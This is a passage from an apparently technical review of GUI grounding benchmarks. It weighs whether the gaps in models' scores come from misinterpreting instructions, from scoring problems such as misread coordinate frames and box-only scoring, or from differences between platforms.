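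GUI-G2-7B, another specialist model, falls 49 points, from 72.02 on the basic tasks to 22.90 on the advanced ones. Between the basic and advanced tasks in MMBench-GUI, it falls about 16 points, from about 87% to 71%, as calculated from Wang and colleagues' platform scores.

Most of the difference comes from what VenusBench-GD counts as advanced. GUI-G2-7B scores 51.43 on function, 23.49 on reasoning and 0.00 on refusal, and the published average weights these by the number of items:

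(700 × 51.43 + 1,107 × 23.49 + 900 × 0.00) / 2,707 = 22.90

Without the refusal items, the average would be 34.3. The function items most closely resemble MMBench-GUI's advanced instructions. On them, the model scores 20.6 points below its basic average, not far from its 16-point drop in MMBench-GUI.

The zero on refusal is weak evidence of misinterpretation, because most of the specialist models in the test score zero or close to it, including some that do well on function. A model trained only on instructions that have a target may always return a point, which Zhou and colleagues call overfitting. GPT-4o has the opposite profile. It scores 6.62 on the basic tasks and 16.59 on the advanced ones, because it correctly refused 43% of the impossible instructions, which doesn't require accurate coordinates.

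The scores also depend on how Zhou and colleagues chose their items. They ran five existing models on the candidate items, removed most of those that all five got right, and sampled difficult, medium and easy items in a ratio of 4:4:2. A low score therefore partly reflects which items those five models found hard. Unlike in MMBench-GUI, the basic and function items aren't two wordings for the same targets.

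Results on UI-Vision fit this view less well. Zhao and colleagues' POINTS-GUI-G-8B scores 63.2 on basic instructions, 55.6 on functional ones and 30.9 on spatial ones, which identify an element by its position relative to others. Its score drops 7.6 points from basic to functional instructions, much less than from basic to spatial ones. Several other models do no worse on functional instructions than on basic ones. UI-TARS-7B scores 20.1 on basic and 24.3 on functional instructions, and MAI-UI-2B scores 41.0 and 41.2. Perhaps these models miss so many of UI-Vision's targets for other reasons that the wording hardly matters. But if working out an element's purpose were the main difficulty everywhere, functional instructions should have been harder for them too.

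Instructions that refer to position are difficult for models in UI-Vision but not in MMBench-GUI or VenusBench-GD. MMBench-GUI includes position in its basic instructions, where it presumably helps. VenusBench-GD also treats position as basic, and GUI-G2-7B scores slightly higher on that benchmark's spatial items (71.33) than on those that name an element's type or text (68.07). The tests may differ because "in the lower-left corner" gives the place directly, while "to the left of the search bar" requires the model to find something else first. A test's average for "basic" instructions depends heavily on the number and kind of position words they contain.

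*UI-E2I-Synth* (2025) introduces yet another scale, a benchmark that labels each instruction by how implicit it is.

### When people do the interpreting

OSWorld-G provides a better comparison than any of these, because every item has both wordings. For the refined one, Xie and colleagues relied on features such as color and shape, so in effect a person works out which element the instruction means and the model only has to find it. The scores below come from Zhao and colleagues for the original wording and Shi and colleagues for the refined one:

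| Model | Original wording | Refined wording | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 55.1 | 67.7 | 12.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 52.8 | 64.2 | 11.4 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 59.6 | 70.2 | 10.6 |
| Jedi-7B | 54.1 | 63.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.6 | 69.0 | 8.4 |

A gain of 8 to 13 points without any change to the model is good evidence that misinterpreting the instruction causes a fair number of misses. The refined wording may also include more information about the element's position, so better interpretation probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

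Xie and colleagues found that their Jedi model performed about as well as UI-TARS-72B when given refined instructions. They conclude that small models already have enough "pure grounding ability" and that the advantage of larger ones may lie in background knowledge. This is hard to accept, because Jedi-7B was only 3 points behind UI-TARS-72B with the original wording (54.1 to 57.1), which left little advantage to explain. And a model that still fails on more than a third of the items after a person has interpreted the instructions doesn't have enough grounding ability.

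OSWorld-G also sorts its items by the skills they require, and one item can require several. UI-TARS-72B scores 69.4 on items that involve matching text, 60.6 on recognizing elements such as icons, 62.9 on understanding layout and 45.6 on fine manipulation, such as cursor placement. The gap between text and icons fits the view that models misinterpret instructions, since a model told to save a file has to know that a floppy disk icon means saving. But the lowest score is for fine manipulation, where the instruction can be clear and the difficulty is hitting a tiny area.

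### Training models to interpret

If misinterpretation causes many of the misses, then helping a model interpret instructions should raise its scores on advanced instructions and do little for basic ones. Zhou and colleagues found roughly this when they compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning version did slightly worse on the basic tasks, but 22.8% better on the reasoning items and 12.2% better on the function items. Reasoning before clicking doesn't give the model finer image patches, so the gain most likely comes from choosing the right target.

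On ScreenSpot-Pro, however, the reasoning version scored lower than the direct one, 46.6% to 54.6%. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) likewise notes that general step-by-step reasoning often makes grounding worse. It describes a narrower kind of reasoning from its team's earlier model, UI-Ins, which restates the instruction from a different perspective before clicking. This turns an advanced instruction into something like a basic one. In a hypothetical example, given the advanced Zotero instruction, UI-Ins might first write that the target is the unchecked box labeled "Search subcollections" and then look for that box.

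UI-Ins learned this in two stages. It first trained on examples that included restatements from four perspectives. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training reinforces the more successful ones. According to the report, models trained only on coordinates in the first stage often undergo a "policy collapse" in the second, where their attempts become too similar for the model to learn much from comparing them. Varied restatements help prevent this. The trained model also combined perspectives and used some that weren't among the original four.

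Shi and colleagues list MMBench-GUI scores for two models of the same size, UI-Ins-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B. Averaged over the platforms, UI-Ins-7B scores about 89% on basic instructions and InfiGUI-G1-7B about 88%, but on advanced instructions UI-Ins-7B leads by 77% to 73%. This is the expected pattern, though the lead is uneven (11 points on macOS, none on Linux). The models also differ in ways other than their use of restatements.

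BiGrounder trains a model in the opposite direction as well: given a position on the screen, it has to write an instruction for the element there. In ordinary training data, each element comes with only a few wordings, while real users might ask for it in dozens of ways. Shi and colleagues first trained the model on about 4.5 million examples, half in each direction. They then used reinforcement learning, which went as follows for each target:

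1. The model sees the screenshot and the target's position and writes four instructions.
2. A program compares each one with the original instruction using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are from vectors that represent their words. If the score is below 0.85, the instruction earns nothing and the original replaces it in the next step.
3. The same model tries to locate the target four times from each instruction and earns a reward for each hit.
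4. An instruction that passed step 2 earns its BERTScore as a reward, but only if at least one of the four attempts hit the target.

The last step matters because similar wording can refer to a different element. The model rewrote the instruction "Click star to save this page" as one about clicking the star to follow the repository. This version passed the similarity threshold with a BERTScore of 0.86, but it received no credit because attempts to follow it didn't lead back to the target. A version about bookmarking the page scored 0.92 and did lead back. Shi and colleagues also checked 300 generated instructions by hand and found 27 wrong ones. The similarity threshold caught 5 of these, and testing whether the model could reach the target by following the instruction caught 25.

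The MMBench-GUI results appear to fit this view closely. Shi and colleagues report that the base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and BiGrounder-4B both hit about 90% of targets with basic instructions. With advanced instructions, accuracy rises from about 72% for the base model to 85% for BiGrounder-4B. On Windows, the basic score falls from 88.6 to 85.5, while the advanced score rises from 61.8 to 78.1. On Android, BiGrounder-4B scores 93.5 with both types of instruction. The exception is Linux, where the basic score also rises, by almost 14 points.

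However, Shi and colleagues report scores for Qwen3-VL-4B that are almost identical, platform by platform, to those Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model twice the size. One of the two papers has probably mislabeled a row, so the baseline, and therefore the size of the gain on advanced instructions, is less certain than it looks.

Shi and colleagues' controlled runs are safer to rely on, although they give only overall scores. After the first stage of training, the model scored 81.0 on MMBench-GUI. Reinforcement learning on locating elements alone raised this to 85.3, and adding the instruction-writing half raised it to 87.5. A run with extra attempts at locating reached only 85.1, so more practice alone doesn't explain the additional 2.2 points. But two-thirds of the total improvement came from training on locating alone, and it is unclear how much of that was better interpretation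 and how much was better aim.

### Misses on plain descriptions

However, models also miss when there is little to interpret. GTA1-72B missed 9.2% of its targets with basic instructions and 21.5% with advanced ones. If the factors behind the basic misses cause as many misses under advanced instructions, they account for over 40% of the advanced misses. On Linux they account for about two-thirds, because the model missed 30% of the targets there even when the basic instructions described them.

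The reply is strongest for the general-purpose models whose scores started the dispute. GPT-4o hit 1.5% of the Windows targets with basic instructions. In VenusBench-GD, it hit 4.53% of the items that simply name an element's type or text, such as an instruction to locate the text "Liu Chun". A model that can answer most questions about a screen surely understands such an instruction. Misinterpretation therefore can't explain why GPT-4o missed almost all of these targets, though it may explain why good grounders do worse with advanced instructions.

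Comparing two models also gives some evidence against this view. InternVL3-72B did far better than UI-TARS-72B-DPO on the easy content questions. If advanced instructions test whether a model understands what the parts of a screen do, InternVL3-72B should lose fewer points when the wording changes. It loses slightly more, about 20 points compared with 17 for UI-TARS. (Zhao and colleagues list its platform scores under the name InternVL3-78B, with the same average.) Recognizing the right answer among four to six options may be a different skill from finding the one element on a screen that serves a purpose. UI-TARS may have learned to find elements from its training on interfaces without getting better at choosing among answers.

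Defenders of the view can answer that plain descriptions need interpreting too. Zhou and colleagues reviewed errors on their basic tasks and found that some models focused on one striking feature in a description, ignored the others, and chose an element that only partly matched. Other models found the right region of the screen but chose a neighboring element. At least the first kind of error is a failure to use the whole instruction, even though the instruction describes color and shape rather than purpose.

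Shi and colleagues' rewording test gives a rough idea of how many misses depend on the instruction's wording. They had GPT-4o write three more versions of each refined instruction in OSWorld-G, with the same meaning and amount of visual detail, and people checked the results. Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded with all four versions for 56.0% of the items and with at least one for 73.4%. For the 17.4% in between, success depended on the wording, although in some of these cases the clicks may have been near the target's edge and happened to land on either side of it.

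The model failed the remaining 26.6% of items however the instruction was worded. The 54 items that call for a refusal, which the model almost never gave, account for up to 9.6 percentage points. In at least 17% of the items, therefore, the target was on the screen and people had already done most of the interpreting, but none of the four descriptions led the model to the target.

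## The view that much of the gap comes from how answers are scored

A third view is that many misses come from the scoring, whereas the two views above treat each miss as the model's error. A scoring program may interpret coordinates in the wrong frame and mark a correct answer wrong, or it may reject a click that would have worked because it fell outside the annotated rectangle. Using the wrong frame can lower a score from near 80% to near zero, while rejecting clicks that would have worked usually lowers it by a few points at most.

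### Reading an answer in the wrong frame

Many models give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000 in both directions, whatever the size of the screen. Software then has to convert the numbers to pixels:

x_pixel = x / 1000 × width

y_pixel = y / 1000 × height

On a screen of 1024 by 768 pixels, the answer (500, 500) means the pixel (512, 384), the center of the screen. A program that treats the answer as pixel coordinates puts the click 12 pixels too far left and 116 pixels too low. The error grows with distance from the top left corner, and (900, 900) would land below the bottom edge of the screen. Even a model that locates every target perfectly would then score only slightly above zero.

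The horizontal error is larger on wider screens. The center of the Zotero checkbox is at (728, 469) on a 1920 by 1080 screen, which is about (379, 434) on the 0 to 1000 scale. If those scaled coordinates are treated as pixels, the point falls 275 pixels to the left of the rectangle.

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) measured how much coordinate format can affect a score. Its 1,500 items require precise pointing, and its prompt told every general-purpose model to answer in pixels, not normalized coordinates. Three models mostly answered on the 0 to 1000 scale anyway. Converting those answers to pixels raised Gemini 3.7 Flash from 3.1% to 78.1%, Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%, and Qwen3.6 Flash from 1.5% to 31.9%.

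Sacco and colleagues kept the low figures as the official scores because they wanted answers that software could execute unchanged. That rule is reasonable for testing whether a model follows the requested format. But one line of arithmetic corrects the format, and the official 3.1% barely measures whether Gemini found the targets.

They converted the answers of only these three models, and several others probably have the same problem. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for OSWorld, a test made up of whole tasks on a desktop computer. Some models that miss nearly everything in PointerBench complete most of these tasks:

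| Model | PointerBench | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.7% | 63.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 3.1% | 73.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2.5% | 75.2% |

None of these OSWorld runs used an accessibility tree or let the model act by writing code. An agent can do some things with the keyboard alone, but it probably could not complete three quarters of the tasks if it missed 97% of its click targets. A misread frame is the obvious explanation for the bottom four rows, though this is an inference until someone converts the raw answers.

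### Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o

The near-zero grounding scores in MMBench-GUI started much of this dispute, so it matters whether they have the same cause. Wang and colleagues wrote their own prompts for the proprietary models and used a separate function to extract each model's answers. In describing the setup, they don't state which coordinate frame they requested from GPT-4o or Claude 3.7, or which one they assumed.

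Claude's scores on other tests don't fit its 4.66% in MMBench-GUI. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) lists Claude 3.7 at 87.6% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 27.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. ByteDance Seed reported the same ScreenSpot-Pro score for Claude when it announced UI-TARS-1.5, a competing model, and had no obvious reason to overstate a rival's performance. ScreenSpot-Pro has much smaller targets than most tests, so a model that hits more than a quarter of them should hit far more than 5% in MMBench-GUI.

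Scores on whole tasks can be compared more closely, because MMBench-GUI took its Linux tasks from OSWorld. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 3.7 completed 10.28% of the single-application Linux tasks when Wang and colleagues ran it, but 35.8% of the tasks in the official results that Yutori copied. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had similar scores in both (29.82% and 27.3%), and UI-TARS-72B-DPO did slightly better in MMBench-GUI (31.38%) than in the official results (25.8%). The two task lists aren't identical, but that should affect all three models. Something specific to Claude in Wang and colleagues' setup seems to have lowered its score.

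One candidate is a frame based on a shrunken screenshot. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of privacy protection for agents, prompts Claude to give positions in a frame of 705 by 1567. UI-TARS gets the screenshot's real pixel size, and most other models get a frame of 1000 by 1000. Claude's frame has the proportions of a 1080 by 2400 phone screen, so it is probably the size to which software shrinks the image before Claude receives it. If a desktop screenshot had the same limit on its longer side, the center of the Zotero checkbox would be at about (594, 383) in Claude's frame. A program that treated these coordinates as real screen pixels would click 60 pixels left of the rectangle and 74 pixels above it.

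If this explanation is right, Claude should score normally on screenshots small enough not to be shrunk. With basic instructions, Claude hit 13.69% of the targets on iOS and 12.46% on macOS, but only 1.48% on Windows and 1.05% on Linux. The explanation would account for this pattern if the iOS and macOS sets contained more small images, but larger targets on those platforms could also produce it. MMBench-GUI records the size of every screenshot, so researchers could use Claude's raw answers to determine whether image size explains the difference.

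The case that scoring explains the gap is weaker for GPT-4o. *Mobile-Agent-v3* lists it at 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and it also did badly on the simplest items in VenusBench-GD. It may have been poor at giving positions, or several groups may have misread its answers in the same way. The rescaling of GPT-5's answers in GUI-Primitives shows that such misreading is a real possibility for OpenAI's models, but it is not evidence about what happened with GPT-4o.

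### Other scores that look wrong

The CVPR supplement to MMBench-GUI contains stronger signs that the scoring lost correct answers. Two models in it do much worse than smaller models from the same families, and they do so in a strange way:

| Model | iOS, basic | iOS, advanced | Android, basic | Android, advanced | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiGUI-G1-3B | 94.59 | 80.00 | 91.57 | 78.03 | 72.85 |
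| InfiGUI-G1-7B | 8.28 | 18.79 | 21.35 | 38.03 | 27.58 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 93.31 | 75.45 | 94.10 | 74.65 | 78.11 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 74.52 | 80.91 | 48.60 | 80.85 | 71.33 |

InfiGUI-G1-7B located only 8% of the elements described to it on iOS. That score is very unlikely to reflect its ability, because the 3-billion-parameter version located 95% and Zhao and colleagues report a much higher figure for the same 7B model. OpenCUA-32B has a narrower problem. It hit 81% of the Android targets when given only their purpose, but 49% when given their appearance and position. With OpenCUA-7B's basic scores on macOS, iOS, Android and the web, its overall score would have been about 81 instead of 71.

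When Sacco and colleagues ran each of these models with its own prompt and answer format, the larger models scored higher. InfiGUI-G1-7B scored 39.6% on PointerBench, compared with 30.7% for the smaller model, and OpenCUA-32B scored 50.9%, compared with 47.3% for OpenCUA-7B.

The content scores have problems too. Claude 3.7 did badly on questions that it had written itself, and the earlier Claude 3.5 did little better. It scored 41.54 on the easy ones to GPT-4o's 60.16. On three other tests of reading screens and web pages, ByteDance's *UI TARS 72B SFT* has the two models about level:

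- 78.2 for Claude 3.5 and 78.5 for GPT-4o on VisualWebBench
- 90.4 and 87.7 on WebSRC
- 83.1 and 82.3 on the short-answer version of ScreenQA

The same page undermines the double dissociation between reading and pointing, which depended on UI-TARS being good at grounding and poor at understanding content. UI-TARS-72B scores 82.8, 89.3 and 88.6 on these tests, ahead of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on two of them. ByteDance reported these scores itself, and the version in MMBench-GUI had gone through further training. But if the model reads screens well, its 40.18 in MMBench-GUI probably reflects the form of its answers more than its understanding, and the best example of a model that points well but reads badly no longer holds.

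Later content scores may not be on the same scale. The printed formula for level 1 allows at most 83.3, but *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports 94.4 on the hard questions for its 32-billion-parameter model, and *Mobile-Agent-v3* reports 90.9 for GUI-Owl. *ScaleCUA* also reports that its smallest model scored 83.6 on the easy questions, 16.6 points above Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If 83.6 is a plain percentage and Qwen's 66.98 includes the credit factor, Qwen answered between 80 and 89% of the questions correctly, and most or all of that lead comes from the difference in scale.

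The evidence for misread answers varies by model. Converting the raw answers directly showed the frame error for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Qwen3.6 Flash. For InfiGUI-G1-7B and OpenCUA-32B, comparison with smaller models in the same family makes it nearly certain that answers were lost, but doesn't show how the program lost them. Claude 3.7's grounding score is very probably too low, most likely because of a misread frame. GPT-4o's score could be about right.

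### Clicks that miss the rectangle and still work

Even when the program reads the coordinates correctly, box scoring can reject a click that does what the user wanted. On a shop's website, a product's picture and name may both link to the product's page. If the annotator drew the rectangle only around the name, a click on the picture counts as a miss.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, proposed to judge a click by its effect instead. Let o(*s*, *p*) be the outcome of clicking point *p* when the interface is in state *s*. For a target with the annotated box *b*, the target outcome o_b is the most common outcome among the points inside the box, ignoring points where a click does nothing. The points that achieve the same thing as the target are then

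E(*s*, *b*) = {*p* : o(*s*, *p*) = o_b}

A click is outcome-correct if it falls anywhere in E. Box scoring uses *b* instead of E, so it marks working clicks outside the box as wrong and clicks on any unresponsive areas inside it as correct.

To find E on a real page, they built a probe that clicks on many points in a browser. For each point:

1. The probe moves the pointer there, waits 120 milliseconds and records the page. Recording it at this stage keeps changes caused by hovering from counting as effects of the click.
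2. It clicks, waits for the page to settle and records the page again.
3. It assigns the click the first outcome that fits from a fixed list: going to another page, opening a new window, sending a change to the server, opening a dialog, changing the visible page, or doing nothing.
4. It blocks the new page or the change to the server, and it reloads the page after any click that had an effect, so that the next click starts from the same state.

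They ran it on Gitea, a site for hosting code, with about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 pages, and on an online shop built with Django Oscar. On Gitea, 17.7% of the 4,970 working elements had a box that didn't match the results of clicking, nearly always because something else on the page did the same thing. For example, users can open a change in a list of code changes by clicking either its identifier or its description. In the shop, the share was 31.2%.

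Yuan and colleagues then gave three grounders instructions such as "Click the link '1.25.0'" and executed their clicks. On Gitea, 18 to 21% of the clicks counted as wrong under box scoring had the intended result, as did 30 to 38% of those in the shop.

Instructions of this kind favor the result, because a model can't tell which of two links with the same text the annotator chose. On 193 Gitea items with such duplicates, the models hit the annotated copy only 28.5 to 35.2% of the time but got the right outcome 90.7 to 100% of the time. So the researchers had a language model rewrite every instruction as a task that a user might give. The example above became "Go to the admin configuration page". The shares stayed fairly high, at 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% in the shop. (About a tenth of the rewrites were clearly unfit, according to a check of 100 of them.) Accuracy under both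 rules was:

| Site and model | Direct, box | Direct, outcome | Task, box | Task, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 |
| Gitea, GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 72.6 |
| Gitea, Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Shop, UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 91.3 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| Shop, GTA1-7B | 90.1 | 92.6 | 78.5 | 84.7 |
| Shop, Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3 | 92.3 | 73.9 | 82.3 |

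The measured gains on the direct instructions are probably too small. On Gitea, 135 of GTA1-7B's rejected clicks (3.8% of the items) worked, but its accuracy rose by only about 2 points because some clicks inside the box didn't produce the expected outcome. Clicking the exact center of the box also failed on 1.9% of the items, so most of this loss probably comes from small changes in the pages between runs.

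The table is also relevant to the view that models misinterpret instructions, because changing from direct instructions to tasks resembles the change from basic to advanced instructions in MMBench-GUI. When tasks replace direct instructions, UI-Venus loses 11.7 points in the shop under box scoring but 7.1 under outcome scoring. For the three models, between 32 and 39% of the drop in the shop came from the scoring rule, compared with about a tenth or less on Gitea. A user's task often fits several elements equally well, so box scoring may exaggerate how badly models interpret such instructions on some websites.

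### From two websites to a public benchmark

ScreenSpot-V2 consists of still images, so nobody can execute clicks on them. Yuan and colleagues judged 360 rejected clicks from 11 models by eye, without knowing which model made each one. They could decide 343 cases, and judged that the click would have worked in 22 of these (6.4%). Two outside reviewers judged 60 of the clicks and mostly agreed with the original judgments.

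Nearly all of the working clicks were on web pages, where the share was 14.4%, compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screenshots. Yuan and colleagues explain that web pages often offer the same action through several elements, while a button in an ordinary desktop or phone program usually responds in only one area.

The better models benefited more. Among rejected clicks that came from at least one of the three 7- to 8-billion-parameter grounders, 20.6% would have worked, compared with 2.9% of those that came only from 3-billion-parameter models. This makes sense because many of a strong model's remaining "errors" are clicks on the other copy of the right link, while a weak model's misses are more varied.

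Correcting for this raises the models' ScreenSpot-V2 scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gains the most, from 93.4 to 95.2, which cuts UI-Venus-1.5-8B's lead over it from 2.9 points to 1.7. The correction for each model is rough. GTA1-7B's, for example, depends on 33 audited clicks.

A point or two matters when models are this close. Yuan and colleagues collected 58 published comparisons between a new model and the best earlier one of its size, and the median gap on ScreenSpot-V2 was 1.15 points. Random variation is about as large:

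- Training the same 3-billion-parameter model with a different random seed changed its score by up to 2.6 points.
- With only 1,272 items in the test, the difference between two strong models is uncertain by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in either direction.

More training runs and more test items reduce both kinds of noise but not the undercount, because box scoring rejects the same working clicks every time.

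However, the undercount explains little of the low scores on MMBench-GUI. GTA1-72B missed about 80 of the benchmark's 618 web targets and about 470 targets on other platforms. If 14.4% of the web misses and 1% of the others would have worked, its overall score is about half a point too low. If a third of the web misses would have worked, as in the online shop, the score is nearly a point too low. Some of MMBench-GUI's web screenshots come from ScreenSpot-V2, so there is some basis for applying these shares to it.

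Reinforcement learning usually rewards a grounder only for clicks inside the box, but Yuan and colleagues found that also rewarding equivalent clicks made little difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times with the extra reward and three times without it, and the average difference was within a quarter of a point on all four test sets. The models trained on boxes had already learned to click some working copy of the target, so the extra reward could add little.

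### Prompts, zoom and overlays

Besides marking errors such as misread frames and rejected clicks, a score depends on how researchers put the question to the model and what help they allow it. *ClawGUI* (2026) reports that differences in prompt order, coordinate convention, image resolution and sampling temperature (how much randomness goes into an answer) together shift accuracy by several points between implementations. *ClawGUI* fixed all of these choices for each model and reproduced 95.8% of the official results it checked.

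Fitting the setup to each model also creates problems. *MedSPOT* (2026), a grounding test on medical software, used separate code to read each model's coordinates and allowed GUI-Actor a margin of 14 pixels, because that model picks image patches of about that size. On the Zotero checkbox, this margin would enlarge a strip from 149 by 24 pixels to 177 by 52, more than two and a half times the area. The allowance is understandable, but a score with it isn't comparable to one without it.

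In PointerBench, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51.6% when it answered directly and 72.7% with a medium amount of reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a small amount of reasoning lowered the score slightly, correcting 22 answers but making 49 correct ones wrong, while a medium amount raised it. The "Pro" versions of GPT-5.6 did much worse than the ordinary ones (44.7% against 72.7% for Luna). Sacco and colleagues limited the length of answers and didn't retry those that reached the limit, so the Pro models' extra reasoning may have used up the space before they gave a position.

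A model can also fail items because it cannot give its answer in the required form. In PointerBench's text portion, 134 of the 500 items require a box around some text, and most specialist models can return only a point. GTA1-32B scored 29.6% on the whole text portion but about 40% on the items that required only a point.

Zooming often helps, as it did for Qwen-UI-Agent on ScreenSpot-Pro. A related method, Multi-View Prediction (MVP), has the model answer for several altered views of the screenshot and combines the answers. In PointerBench, MVP raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 42.9% to 51.2% and Qwen3-VL-32B from 50.7% to 59.3%, so the smaller model with MVP scored slightly higher than the larger one without it. But GUI-RC, which also combines several predictions, lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 40.6% to 37.5%.

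Set-of-mark overlays change the task more radically. A separate program detects the elements on the screen and draws a numbered box around each, and the model answers with a number. The model doesn't produce coordinates, so it can't make an error by using the wrong coordinate frame. But its score depends partly on the detector, because it can't choose an element the detector missed. The marks may also cover small icons. Wang and colleagues gave models neither marks nor an accessibility tree, so the models' scores are a poor guide to how an agent with such help would do, even where the answers were scored correctly.

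The gains from zoom and overlays show that a low score measures a model in one particular setup, and that changing the setup can be enough to raise it. They don't show that the original scoring was wrong, because a model that finds an icon only after enlarging it did fail to find it in the full screenshot.

### Misses that better scoring would leave

Correct scoring would make some of the gaps much smaller but would not close them. If Claude 3.7 hit 27.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, it clearly had some ability to locate elements, but ByteDance Seed reported 61.6% for UI-TARS-1.5. Qwen3.8 Max still misses 45% of PointerBench's targets after the conversion. Claude Fable 5, which answers in the requested frame and leads that test, misses 30% of the text targets.

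Reading coordinates in the wrong frame also can't explain why Qwen2-VL-7B located many more targets on ScreenSpot-Pro once it had an output head that picks image patches. The unmodified model hit 55.3% of the targets on the easier ScreenSpot, which it could hardly have done if the researchers had misread its coordinates, so it really did have trouble with small targets on large screens.

Scoring also doesn't account for most of the effect of wording. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, all three models still lost 7 to 15 points under outcome scoring when direct instructions were reworded as tasks. In ROSE, models clicked in regions where they had correctly counted no targets, and no change of frame or box would make those clicks correct.

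On desktop software, almost all clicks scored as misses seem to be real errors. GTA1-72B missed 30% of the Linux targets in MMBench-GUI even when the instructions described them. If the result of the ScreenSpot-V2 audit also holds here, about 99 in 100 of those misses would have failed on a real computer too.

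## Does accuracy depend on the operating system or on what the screens contain?

Models locate elements more accurately on phone screens than on desktop screens, and in MMBench-GUI most of them do worst on Linux. That benchmark tests Linux with GIMP, LibreOffice and a few other programs, and Android with 20 apps such as YouTube and Weibo, so the gap between them could come from the operating system or from the software. Results by type of target, and experiments that enlarge part of the same screen, suggest that small icons and a lack of suitable training data explain much of the difference in accuracy.

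### Grounding scores on six platforms

The table shows the percentage of targets that five models hit, with basic instructions first and advanced ones second. InternVL3-72B and UI-TARS-72B-DPO were the best models in the first results Wang and colleagues published in 2025. MAI-UI-32B comes from the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, published at the end of that year, and POINTS-GUI-G-8B comes from Zhao and colleagues. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of models for operating desktops, phones and browsers.

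| Platform | InternVL3-72B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B | MAI-UI-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 70.1 / 42.6 | 78.6 / 51.8 | 91.5 / 68.8 | 93.7 / 68.4 | 93.0 / 78.7 |
| macOS | 75.7 / 52.3 | 80.3 / 62.7 | 92.5 / 77.5 | 87.5 / 75.7 | 92.8 / 87.6 |
| Linux | 59.2 / 41.3 | 68.6 / 51.5 | 76.4 / 67.4 | 85.9 / 69.9 | 86.9 / 77.6 |
| iOS | 93.6 / 80.6 | 90.8 / 81.2 | 97.1 / 90.6 | 97.1 / 88.8 | 97.1 / 92.4 |
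| Android | 92.7 / 78.6 | 93.0 / 80.0 | 96.1 / 89.0 | 97.2 / 90.1 | 98.0 / 93.2 |
| Web | 90.7 / 65.9 | 88.1 / 68.5 | 96.1 / 84.7 | 95.8 / 84.4 | 96.1 / 92.5 |
| Overall | 72.2 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 91.3 |

UI-TARS's published overall score seems slightly too low, since its platform scores average about 76. Shi and colleagues report an overall score of 87.5 for BiGrounder-4B, which is between the scores in the last two columns.

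All five models score higher on both phone systems than on any desktop system, with either kind of instruction. The gap between the web and phones has nearly closed. With advanced instructions, InternVL3-72B scored 12.7 points lower on the web than on Android, while MAI-UI-32B scored only 0.7 points lower. The real difference may be even smaller, because box scoring wrongly rejects more clicks on web pages than elsewhere.

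Accuracy on Windows and macOS has come close to accuracy on Android only when the instruction describes the element. With basic instructions, InternVL3-72B scored 23 points lower on Windows than on Android, and MAI-UI-32B scores 5 points lower. With advanced instructions, MAI-UI-32B still scores 14.5 points lower on Windows, and the two 2026 models score more than 20 points lower.

Accuracy on Linux remains lower with both kinds of instruction. On basic instructions, its gap to Android has shrunk by two thirds, from 33.5 percentage points for InternVL3-72B to 11.1 for MAI-UI-32B. But the ratio between the two miss rates hasn't shrunk. InternVL3-72B's miss rate was 5.6 times as high on Linux as on Android, and MAI-UI-32B's is between six and seven times as high. The newer ratio is rough because MAI-UI-32B missed only 7 of 356 Android targets, compared with 25 of 191 on Linux.

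### How much of this could be chance

For a score *p* on *n* items, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

GTA1-72B scored 70.16% on the 191 basic Linux items, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, so it could easily have scored 65% or 75% on a different sample of similar items. Its score of 96.35% on Android has a margin of only 2 points, so chance can't explain the 26-point difference.

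Smaller differences are less certain. MAI-UI-32B's scores on Linux and Windows differ by 6.1 points with basic instructions, just above the 5.7-point margin of error. POINTS-GUI-G-8B's 1.6-point difference between Linux and macOS is well within the margin of error, as is InternVL3-72B's 1.3-point difference between Linux and Windows with advanced instructions.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which is doubtful for macOS. MMBench-GUI has one easy question per screenshot and 84 easy macOS questions, which implies 84 macOS screenshots. If Wang and colleagues added no more screenshots for level 2, the 345 basic macOS instructions average about four per screenshot. A model that has trouble with one cluttered window may then miss several targets at once, so the real margin for macOS is wider than the formula gives. Windows and Linux have about one instruction per screenshot.

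### Reading and pointing on the same platforms

If models did badly on Linux because its screens were hard to make sense of, they should also answer fewer questions about those screens. Wang and colleagues' results don't show that:

| Platform | InternVL3-72B, easy questions | Hard questions | Basic grounding | Qwen-Max-VL, easy questions | Hard questions | Basic grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
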